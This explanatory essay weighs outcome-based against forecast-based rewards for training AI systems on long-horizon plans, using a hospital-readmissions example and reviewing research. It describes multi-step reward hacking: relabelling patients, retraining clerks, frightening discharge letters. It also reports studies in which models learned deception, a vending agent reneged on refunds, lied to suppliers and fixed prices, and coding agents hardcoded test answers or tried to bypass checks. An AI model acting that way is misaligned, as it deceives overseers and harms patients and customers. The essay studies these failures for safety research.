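# Waiting for outcomes versus forecasting consequences when rewarding long-horizon AI plans

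## What are the two ways of rewarding a long plan?

A long-horizon plan is one whose main effects appear long after someone proposes or begins it, such as reorganising a hospital or changing how a region farms its land. To train an AI system to draft or carry out such plans, developers need to score how good each plan was, and they can do this in two ways. An outcome reward is a score computed from what they observe after carrying out the plan and waiting. A forecast reward is a score computed from someone's prediction, made on the first day, of what the plan will probably lead to.

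Rewarding a one-year plan by its outcome means waiting a year for the result. Luck also affects that result, and a capable system may find ways to alter the measurement. Rewarding the plan by a forecast avoids the wait, but the forecaster can miss distant effects, and the system that wrote the plan can persuade them to be too optimistic. Most of the interesting proposals are compromises between the two methods.

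### How a reward shapes a plan

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the system has done and observed so far to a probability distribution over its next action.

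In the usual notation, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for newcomers, π stands for the policy, r for a reward and γ for a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Every action therefore gets credit for all the rewards that come after it. A system can learn to do something in January that earns nothing until December. Without this credit, a system could not learn long plans from outcome rewards, but the credit also allows it to learn to spend January preparing a trick.

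In an Atari game, the score serves as the reward. A hospital has no built-in score, so the reward has to come from an evaluator, meaning the person, group or AI model whose judgement sets it. Evaluators can give either kind of reward, depending on what they have seen when they grade the plan. A board gives an outcome reward if it grades a plan after studying the hospital's figures at twelve months, and a forecast reward if it grades the same plan on day one from the proposal alone.

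### The hospital example

As a running example, suppose an AI system drafts one-year plans for hospitals that want to reduce readmissions, meaning patients who come back soon after going home. The final result is a score from 0 to 100 that each hospital gets at twelve months, with higher scores for fewer readmissions. Thirty days into the plan, the hospital can count how many discharged patients attended their follow-up appointments. This count is an early measurement, a quantity observed soon after a plan starts and used in place of the final result. On day one, evaluators can read the plan and forecast the score.

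But readmissions can fall either because care improved or because the hospital recorded returning patients under another label, so that they no longer count. Suppose an honest plan improves care and scores 65, while a relabelling plan changes nothing for patients and scores 80. An outcome reward computed from the score is 15 points higher for the relabelling plan.

This is called reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of that name, defines it as achieving high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), expresses the same idea in symbols, where r* is what the designer wants and r̃ is the reward in use. Hacking occurs when training shifts the system towards outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r*.

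Some hacks take more than one step. In month two, the system persuades the hospital to adopt a new admissions category, which looks like harmless tidying. In month nine, it recommends putting returning patients in that category. Neither step raises the score alone. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step when at least two steps were needed to reach the high total and none was enough by itself. They expect multi-step hacking to be much harder to detect than single-step hacking, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

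A forecast reward helps against the relabelling only if the evaluators also ask whether they would want the outcome they foresee, and mark the plan down if they would not. If they only predict the recorded score and they notice the relabelling, they should forecast 80, and the system is rewarded for the trick twelve months sooner. Farquhar and colleagues raise this problem for prediction markets, where traders might spot a hidden trick and bid up the price without revealing why. Even evaluators who judge the outcome itself have only the plan's text to go on, and the system wrote that text.

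### From pure forecast to pure result

The main schemes fit roughly on one line, starting at the forecast end:

1. In a pure forecast reward, evaluators read the hospital plan on day one and their prediction sets the reward; MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) belongs here, since it trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness.
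2. A decision market lets traders bet on the twelve-month score of each available plan, and the prices help decide which plan the hospital carries out.
3. With simulated hindsight, evaluators look at a simulated version of the plan's outcome before they rate it.
4. An early measurement replaces the twelve-month score with follow-up attendance at thirty days.
5. Long-run audits follow a few randomly chosen plans to month twelve and measure those results carefully, while something quicker rewards the rest.
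6. In a pure outcome reward, every plan waits for its twelve-month score.

The ordering is rough. For instance, traders in a decision market make forecasts, but their earnings depend on real results. Where simulated hindsight falls in the ordering depends on who acts inside the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the AI system itself carries out the plan in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

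They drew up a similar six-point scale, which runs from an overseer who imagines finishing the job personally to a full replay in the real world. They claim that, as a rule, the more a reward depends on actual outcomes, the higher the rewards the system will collect, including from hacks, and the less safe it will be, because training can then find strategies that nobody understands. The claim is plausible but rests mostly on argument, since they left mapping the scale in a realistic setting to later work.

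### Paying for honest forecasts

A forecast reward is of little use unless evaluators report what they believe. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters in a way that maximises their expected payment when they report their true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which uses squared error.

Suppose the forecaster reports a probability q that the hospital's score will reach 70. The penalty is (q − x)², where x is 1 if the score reaches 70 and 0 if it does not. Suppose also that the forecaster privately believes the chance is 0.7.

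| Reported probability | Penalty if the score reaches 70 | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster expects the smallest penalty when they report their true belief, whatever that belief is. If p is the true belief and q is the forecast, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If the hospital pays £100 minus £100 times the penalty, the honest forecaster expects £79 and the one who claims certainty expects £70.

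Many sensible-looking payment rules fail this test. If the penalty is the plain distance between q and x instead of its square, the honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1.0 only 0.30, so people are paid to exaggerate. The squared rule also works when evaluators forecast the 0 to 100 score directly. Their best report is then the average of the scores they think possible, weighted by probability.

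A scoring rule needs a result to score the forecast against. The AI system can be rewarded on day one, but the forecaster can't be paid until month twelve, and if the hospital never adopts the plan, the forecast can't be scored at all. The rule also doesn't keep a forecaster honest if they have a larger stake elsewhere, such as a director who would gladly lose £20 to get the plan approved.

### Why this is not the choice between grading steps and grading answers

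Training AI systems in mathematics involves a choice that sounds almost identical to the one between forecasting consequences and waiting for outcomes. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) distinguishes process supervision, which rewards each correct step of reasoning, from outcome supervision, which rewards only a correct final answer.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school math problems. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate full worked solutions. But among the solutions that reached the right answer, human annotators found faulty reasoning in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's.

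On harder problems, the two methods also differed in how often the final answer was correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one grading model on step-by-step labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many candidate solutions. On a set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, the grader trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on final answers.

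Not all later developers took this approach. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with fixed rules that check the final answer, because its developers had seen reward hacking in large training runs that used learned graders, whether of steps or of answers. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that answer checks are reliable when the checker is trustworthy but don't show which steps helped, while step graders give finer feedback but can be wrong.

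In all of these experiments, a program could compare the answer with the key as soon as the model finished, so the developers were choosing where in a solution to give feedback. The designers of the hospital system have to choose when to give it, before or after the outcome is known. Where and when to give feedback are independent choices. An evaluator can give a whole hospital plan a single forecast without grading its steps, and a developer can reward each monthly step separately based on what happened afterwards.

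Grading individual steps does not by itself stop reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues observe that if ordinary training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the system learns a process that looks good and also achieves a high final reward, by whatever means.

Uesato and colleagues give another reason not to carry the mathematics results over. In mathematics, bad reasoning usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good reasoning. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report. Relabelling patients is another example. Uesato and colleagues generally advise using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, but the readmission score is neither reliable nor complete.

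One of their tools comes close to a forecast reward. This grading model estimates, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer. They could train it because they had about 7,000 problems, sampled 96 solutions at a time and could check every answer immediately, whereas a hospital programme produces one result per hospital per year.

### Early history

The idea of rewarding foresight predates the current methods. In 2014, the researcher Paul Christiano described agents he called approval-directed, in an essay preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

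Christiano acknowledged that Arthur, who acts only on what looks good to both himself and Hugh, will play chess moves that Hugh thinks are good instead of moves that are good. The standard illustration became "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first thought was a blunder. AlphaGo had learned from winning, and a program that learned from expert approval probably would not have found the move.

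In the essay, Christiano also warns about rewarding actions in hindsight. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives a reward of 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives, because driving is 99% likely to be best. Christiano suggests either rewarding the action that was best given what Arthur knew beforehand or making the penalty for a collapse very large. Similarly, a hospital plan that puts patients at risk will look excellent at month twelve if, by luck, none are harmed.

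Leike and colleagues put more weight on results. In reward modelling, which they proposed in 2018, people give feedback on a system's behaviour, and a second model learns from that feedback and assigns the rewards. They assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. They said that unaided people cannot judge some outcomes, such as the delayed effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, and suggested that AI assistants help evaluate them. They also noted that feedback on what has already happened comes too late to prevent an unacceptable outcome.

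In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for the research organisation Ought, explicitly contrasted hindsight with foresight. They placed AI systems on a spectrum from process to outcomes, using "process" more broadly than the mathematics papers do. In one of their examples, developers could train an AI business adviser on returns, so that it favours decisions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a well-equipped supervisor. An in-between version starts from decisions people chose in advance and uses predicted long-term figures to pick among those that look equally good.

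They preferred the foresight end, partly for safety and partly because gathering outcome data for long-range forecasting, policy and institutional planning is, they wrote, "somewhere between expensive and impossible". They conceded that a whole system trained directly on one measure will almost always do better on that measure.

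## Why wait for the result, and what does waiting cost?

Ought's researchers preferred to reward foresight, but David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent figures in reinforcement learning, want to reward results. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a Turing Award winner, supervised Silver's doctorate. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that future AI systems will learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions.

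In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges a proposed action before anyone has seen what it leads to. A forecast reward is a form of prejudgement. They would instead use grounded rewards, which come from the environment after the system acts, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a slice of cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the cake.

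The argument for waiting is that evaluators can undervalue good ideas. If a hospital plan is better than the evaluators realise, a forecast reward gives it a low score and training steers the system away from it. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They also argue that a system trained to match expert answers would have explained physical events through spirits 5,000 years ago and through Newton's laws 300 years ago. People got from one set of ideas to the next by testing them against the world.

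Move 37 is the best-known example of an undervalued idea. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, higher up the board than professionals usually play so early. Its model of human play estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

AlphaGo relied on a forecast to choose the move, though, rather than waiting for the game to end. The forecast came from a network that estimates the chance of winning from any position, which DeepMind had trained on the results of about 30 million games that the program played against itself. Silver and Sutton want agents in the real world to have a similar model, which predicts an action's consequences, including the reward, and which the agent keeps correcting as results come in. Their objection is to forecasts that nobody checks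 against results.

The ceiling is probably less solid than they suggest, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have written. But evaluators also undervalue ordinary things. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in everyday advice in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. Raters compare a chatbot's replies as soon as they read them, so training favours agreement and reassurance, even when the user would be better off weeks later if the chatbot had disagreed. The paper calls for developers to measure delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals.

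Go is a misleadingly easy case for rewarding results. The rules determine the winner exactly, the program can't tamper with the count, a computer can play millions of games, and a lost game harms nobody. A one-year hospital plan has none of these advantages. The relabelling plan discussed earlier is an example of how a system might tamper with the score, and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticised Silver and Sutton's proposal on related grounds. The other problems with waiting would remain even if every hospital reported honestly.

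### The system changes before the result arrives

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy after each batch of attempts, and the adjusted policy produces the next batch. The algorithm estimates how a small change to the current policy would change the reward, so it needs attempts from that policy or one very like it. If a plan written in January isn't scored until the following January, training will have long since replaced the policy that wrote it.

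Even delays of a few minutes matter. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) gives timings for language models training on eight high-end chips, where the longest attempt in each batch determines how long the batch takes. An attempt of 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) took 157 seconds at 102 tokens per second and 446 seconds at 36.

Developers can keep the chips busy by generating new attempts while the policy is still updating, though some attempts then come from a slightly older version. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reports that a lag of two updates gave results comparable to training with no lag. In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk by the heads of the company General Reasoning, Taylor and Taylor (2026) say they can normally accept a lag of up to eight updates. If an update takes three minutes, eight updates take 24 minutes, while a year-long wait would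 span about 175,000 updates.

Taylor and Taylor describe three ways to cope with the delay. Developers can wait and leave their chips idle, train on stale attempts, or train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the final result before it arrives. The critic removes the delay, but the system then no longer learns from outcomes alone, and any error in the critic's estimates becomes an error in the training signal.

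For some plans, developers can replay the past instead of waiting. General Reasoning's KellyBench tests AI agents by having them build betting models for a year of Premier League football, then runs those models against historical markets, which avoids the year's wait. The AI models that Taylor and Taylor tested started with £100,000 and lost money on average. Replay works here because an ordinary bet doesn't change who wins the match. It doesn't work for a hospital plan that is meant to change the hospital, because last year's records only cover what happened without the plan.

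### How much of a result is luck?

Suppose the designers simplify the hospital's score to success or failure, and plan A succeeds 55% of the time while plan B succeeds 50% of the time. If one hospital tries plan A and another tries plan B, there is a 27.5% chance that only A succeeds and a 22.5% chance that only B does. Otherwise the two results are the same. A single comparison therefore favours the worse plan nearly as often as the better one.

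To tell the plans apart reliably, the designers need many results. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The number of results they need for each plan is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by luck. For plans A and B,

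n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The designers need 1,560 hospitals for each plan, or 3,120 in all, about half the hospitals in the United States. If the difference between the plans were half as large, they would need roughly four times as many.

| Success rates of the two plans | Approximate results needed per plan |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 384 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
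| 50% and 52.5% | 6,260 |

Training doesn't have to settle every comparison this way, because an algorithm can make a small adjustment after each result and let the luck average out. A score from 0 to 100 also carries more information than a pass or fail. But averaging still takes many results, and rare harms are easy to miss. If a plan has a 2% chance of causing a disaster at each hospital that adopts it, the chance of seeing no disasters across 30 hospitals is about 55%.

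People who grade plans after the event are also prone to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of decisions and their results. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly when the patient lived than when he died, although they knew everything the physician had known beforehand. The students who were asked thought outcomes should not affect such ratings, but they let outcomes affect them anyway.

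A hospital board that grades one plan after one year is in the same position as the students. It may condemn a careful plan because of a bad flu season while believing it is judging the plan's quality. Much of this luck would cancel out over thousands of plans, but few boards will ever grade that many.

### Which action deserves the credit?

A one-year plan contains many actions but produces one score. Suppose the system recommended hiring discharge nurses in February, changing the pharmacy's hours in May and shortening stays in September, and the score rose by eight points. The score doesn't show which change helped, and one of them may have done harm. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on AI agents for long tasks and describes a common pattern in which a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks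 get longer, and researchers respond by creating feedback for individual steps.

Sheer repetition can overcome a good deal of this. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a fairly small language model on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates everyday apps by writing code. They rewarded only attempts that passed every test at the end. Their algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from the reward if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts includes both successes and failures with probability

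1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Larger groups of attempts, along with some changes to keep training stable, raised the model's score on the standard test by more than 50 points, to 86.9%.

A hospital programme could not copy this, because nobody can return a hospital to January and try 32 versions of the same plan. Trying them in 32 different hospitals would mix up the effects of the plans with the differences between the hospitals.

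Some of the difficulty may come from having only one score, and some from the methods that use it. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared data that include the true reward for every step with data that include only the total. They proved that learning from totals is statistically no harder, apart from a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps.

Their method starts with completed plans and their total scores. It searches for a reward function for individual steps whose values add up, as closely as possible, to the observed totals. When the designers use that function to predict the average total of a new policy, the error is at most of the order of

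H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of completed plans, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the old data contain that pair.

The result is surprising because errors can cancel. A reward function might give February's hiring five points too many and May's pharmacy hours five points too few, and still get the total right. The proof relies on many histories passing through the same situation. If the errors before that situation differed between histories, the errors after it could not cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong. Accurate totals therefore limit how much the errors can vary, even when a new policy combines the steps differently.

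Jia and colleagues assume that the old data cover what the new policy does, that one of the candidate functions is correct, that the recorded total is the true one, and that each situation summarises everything relevant about the past. The third assumption fails if a hospital relabels its patients. The fourth often causes trouble with language models, because developers usually treat all the text so far as the situation. Different histories then never lead to the same situation, and C can grow exponentially with the number of actions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 12 actions, C reaches 2¹², or 4,096.

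Even without exponential growth, the guarantee can require a lot of data. When a plan has twice as many steps, the designers need eight times as many completed plans to keep the same error bound. A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studies systems that choose what to try next as they learn. It gives broad conditions under which learning from totals stays efficient. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the reward. Learning from rewards for each step in that problem takes only about the square of the number of features.

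The theorem's result depends on the number of completed plans, regardless of how long each one takes, so it does not shorten the year-long wait for scores. The designers could start 1,000 hospital plans at once, but they would get no final scores until month twelve, and testing an improved policy would take another year. The theorem does allow the completed plans to come from an older policy, so late scores are still useful if the new policy acts much like the old one.

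### The price of each result

Long attempts are expensive even when a computer can check the result. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost of a training task, assuming that attempts will soon average 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts, the task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if developers use it in five runs. Mechanize builds training tasks and is arguing against cheap ones, so it has an interest in a high figure, but readers can redo the sum with other prices. Developers also have to pay for the tasks themselves. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

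In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much less information a language model gains when it has to wait for the result. It can gain about three bits per token when it learns to predict text, but less than one bit per million tokens when it learns from success or failure on long tasks. For month-long projects, Ord quotes the software developer Steve Newman, who calls one bit of learning per month "a slow way to make progress."

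Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that scores for partial success carry more information than a pass or fail, and that knowing whether a plan worked may be worth far more than knowing the wording of a stray internet comment. He has also argued that training on results achieves little for the computing power it uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on this and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

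Cheaper computing would help much less with a hospital plan, because most of the money goes on staff and services. If it cost £200,000 to carry out a plan once, the 3,120 results needed to tell plan A from plan B would cost £624 million.

### Harm that cannot be undone

An outcome reward penalises a bad plan only after someone has carried it out. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They suggest that people could correct a faulty reward as signs of trouble appear, for example by changing the goal of a paperclip-making system before it used up the Earth's resources. This works only if the damage builds up slowly enough for people to notice and stop it.

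Paul Christiano made a similar condition precise in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Under these conditions, learning from results is acceptable because each mistake is small and training can correct the system before they add up.

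In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most that any one decision could cost, T is the total number of decisions, and k is roughly how many decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one. The aim is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, to be no more than about

ρ × k × √T

The total loss from T decisions can never exceed ρ × T, so this limit is informative only when T is greater than k² (ignoring constant factors). If the system drafts 100 hospital plans a year and learns each result a year later, k is 100, and the limit becomes informative only after 10,000 plans, which would take a century. If results came back in a month, k would be about 8, and the limit would become informative after 64 plans, or about eight months.

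The limit is also partly a conjecture. Mathematicians have proved it for a simpler class of learning problems, and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks. He concedes that feedback on some decisions takes years. For those, he would settle for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people believe at the time, a standard that again depends on forecasts.

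The condition also doesn't make a system safe by itself. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand the pieces.

A hospital could reasonably let an AI system learn by trial and error how to word appointment reminders, since a bad choice leads to a few missed visits and the staff can change the wording next week. Trial and error is riskier when the decision is whether to close an emergency department, because by the time the plan is scored at twelve months, the staff may have taken other jobs and patients may have died on the longer drive to another hospital.

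## How can rewarding results teach manipulation?

Suppose a hospital can wait twelve months for its score and accepts the risk of trying plans on real patients. There are still three ways an AI system can earn a high score without improving care.

### Three ways to a false success

The system can corrupt the measurement, as the relabelling plan does.

The AI system can also influence the people who report or judge the result. Suppose ward clerks decide whether a returning patient counts as a readmission or a new case, and the system writes their training material. Over several months, it teaches them to treat most returns as new cases. The clerks then record what they believe is correct, so an investigator who looks for deliberate falsification will find none.

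The system can also achieve the measured result by means nobody wanted. If it writes discharge letters that dwell on infections caught in hospital, frightened patients will stay home when they should come back. Readmissions do fall, and the clerks count them correctly, but some patients get sicker or die.

| Route | Hospital example | How the hospital could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the measurement | Returning patients go under another label | Recount from the original medical notes |
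| Changing the people who report or judge | Clerks learn to see returns as new cases | Ask clerks who have had no contact with the system |
| Using unwanted means | Frightening letters keep patients away | Measure something else, such as deaths at home |

Better measurement of readmissions protects against the relabelling and the biased training, but not against the letters. It may make the letters more attractive, because they still raise the score after the other tricks stop working.

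### Why longer plans make all three easier

Since early actions get credit for the final score, a longer plan gives a system more time to prepare any of these tricks through steps that each have an innocent explanation. It might recommend new records software in January because the software has a convenient category for returning patients, offer to write the clerks' training material in March, and propose in June that discharge letters go out without a doctor's signature.

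A hospital that reviews twelve monthly recommendations one at a time makes twelve checks. But a two-step trick could use any of 66 pairs of recommendations, and a three-step trick could use any of 220 combinations. If the system makes weekly recommendations, there are 1,326 pairs a year. Nearly all are harmless, which makes the few harmful ones hard to find.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on 20 large programming projects, gives practical reasons why long tasks can make cheating easier. An agent that works for hours has time to study how its work will be checked, and several of the attempts to cheat took at least 30 to 40 steps. Large projects also need several kinds of check, each of which can have its own weakness.

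Attempted exploits also used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same project. The longer an honest attempt would take, the more effort an agent can save by cheating.

### Does training on results make models less honest?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues provided some early evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small language model on approval from simulated users, and it learned, for example, to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the model learned to identify those users and treat the rest normally.

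El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on something closer to a commercial result. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles, and the model wrote two messages about each one. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each read both messages and chose the one they preferred.

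El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner and threw the loser away. In a second version of the training, they also taught it to predict the readers' comments. Afterwards, they had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new items for false or harmful content, and human raters checked GPT-4o's accuracy. These are the shares of messages in which it found false content:

| Model and problem | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
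|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, disinformation in campaign statements | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, disinformation in social media posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

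In one sales example, the original model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After training on winners, it advertised "high-quality materials". After training on comments as well, it described the case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and both became more common. Problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while containing less disinformation, so competing for an audience doesn't always lead to more falsehood.

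Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen. The trained model's pitches won only 50.08% of comparisons with the untrained model's, so training made Qwen slightly less honest and barely improved its win rate.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different training methods. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The change in Qwen's social media posts is harder to dismiss, because the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49.

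Real people also preferred the trained model. In 925 comparisons of Llama's sales pitches, they chose the trained version 520 times, or 56.2%. This doesn't show that they chose it because of the false claims.

El and Zou compared the same models before and after training, so their results are fairly good evidence that the training caused the change. However, some of the change might come from extra training of any kind, because the main comparison is with a model that had none. The experiment involved single messages and immediate choices, so it shows that a model can learn to mislead the people whose decisions set its reward, but not that it would learn to set up such deception over several months.

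Some evidence also comes from agents that use tools. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, cites a benchmark by Thaman (2026) in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### Agents that cheat when someone asks for a result

Much of the other evidence comes from experiments that involved no training. Researchers gave a finished model a goal and watched what it did.

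In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the highest average balance so far. The agent promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it, and it told suppliers that it bought only from them when it didn't. In a version with several competing businesses, it also arranged to fix prices.

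These results should worry anyone who wants to put such an agent in charge of a budget, but they don't show that outcome rewards taught the model to lie. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, and it may have interpreted them as permission to lie. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had identified its environment as a simulation, so it may have treated the business as a game.

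In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes draws a similar distinction about o3, an OpenAI model that users had caught lying and cheating. He doesn't count its lies to users as reward hacking, because a finished model normally receives no training reward while people are using it. He points out that outsiders didn't know whether training had rewarded o3 for cheating on some questions.

Zhao and colleagues didn't train any models either. They gave existing coding agents 30 programming projects, from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked, and each of these tests checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written requirements said they should. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

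visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all the agents got close to full marks on the visible tests. For projects under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 points. For projects over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in project size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

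Most of this was not deliberate. Typically, an agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together. This is why one database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, which also suggests that a lot of the problem was lack of skill. But for someone who relies on the visible score, it makes little difference whether the agent cheated or did the job badly.

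There were a few clear cases of cheating. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It submitted a program with stored answers to the visible tests, which let it pass 97% of them but none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between the drafts kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

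Choosing by results can therefore favour cheating even when nobody trains the model on those results. A health authority that tried 50 plans and kept the one with the best recorded score would run the same risk.

### Can good checks stop it?

Desai and colleagues found many more deliberate attempts to cheat, but none that worked. They tested 13 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it, five times on each of the 20 projects, for a total of 1,300 runs. They estimated that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours per project. They then used an AI judge to help search the full record of each run for signs of cheating.

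They found at least one suspicious action in 13.8% of the attempts, spread over 15 of the 20 projects. In 132 attempts (10.2%), the finished work contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks, but none of these earned any reward.

GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same projects. Long projects therefore don't make cheating inevitable. The comparison doesn't show which differences in training caused the gap.

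The checks held up partly because, before releasing the benchmark, Desai and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of passing without doing the work, and fixed 12 weaknesses that this revealed. They also kept some tests hidden until scoring and looked for tampering with the test equipment. In SpecBench, by contrast, the hidden tests measured the gap but did not affect which draft won.

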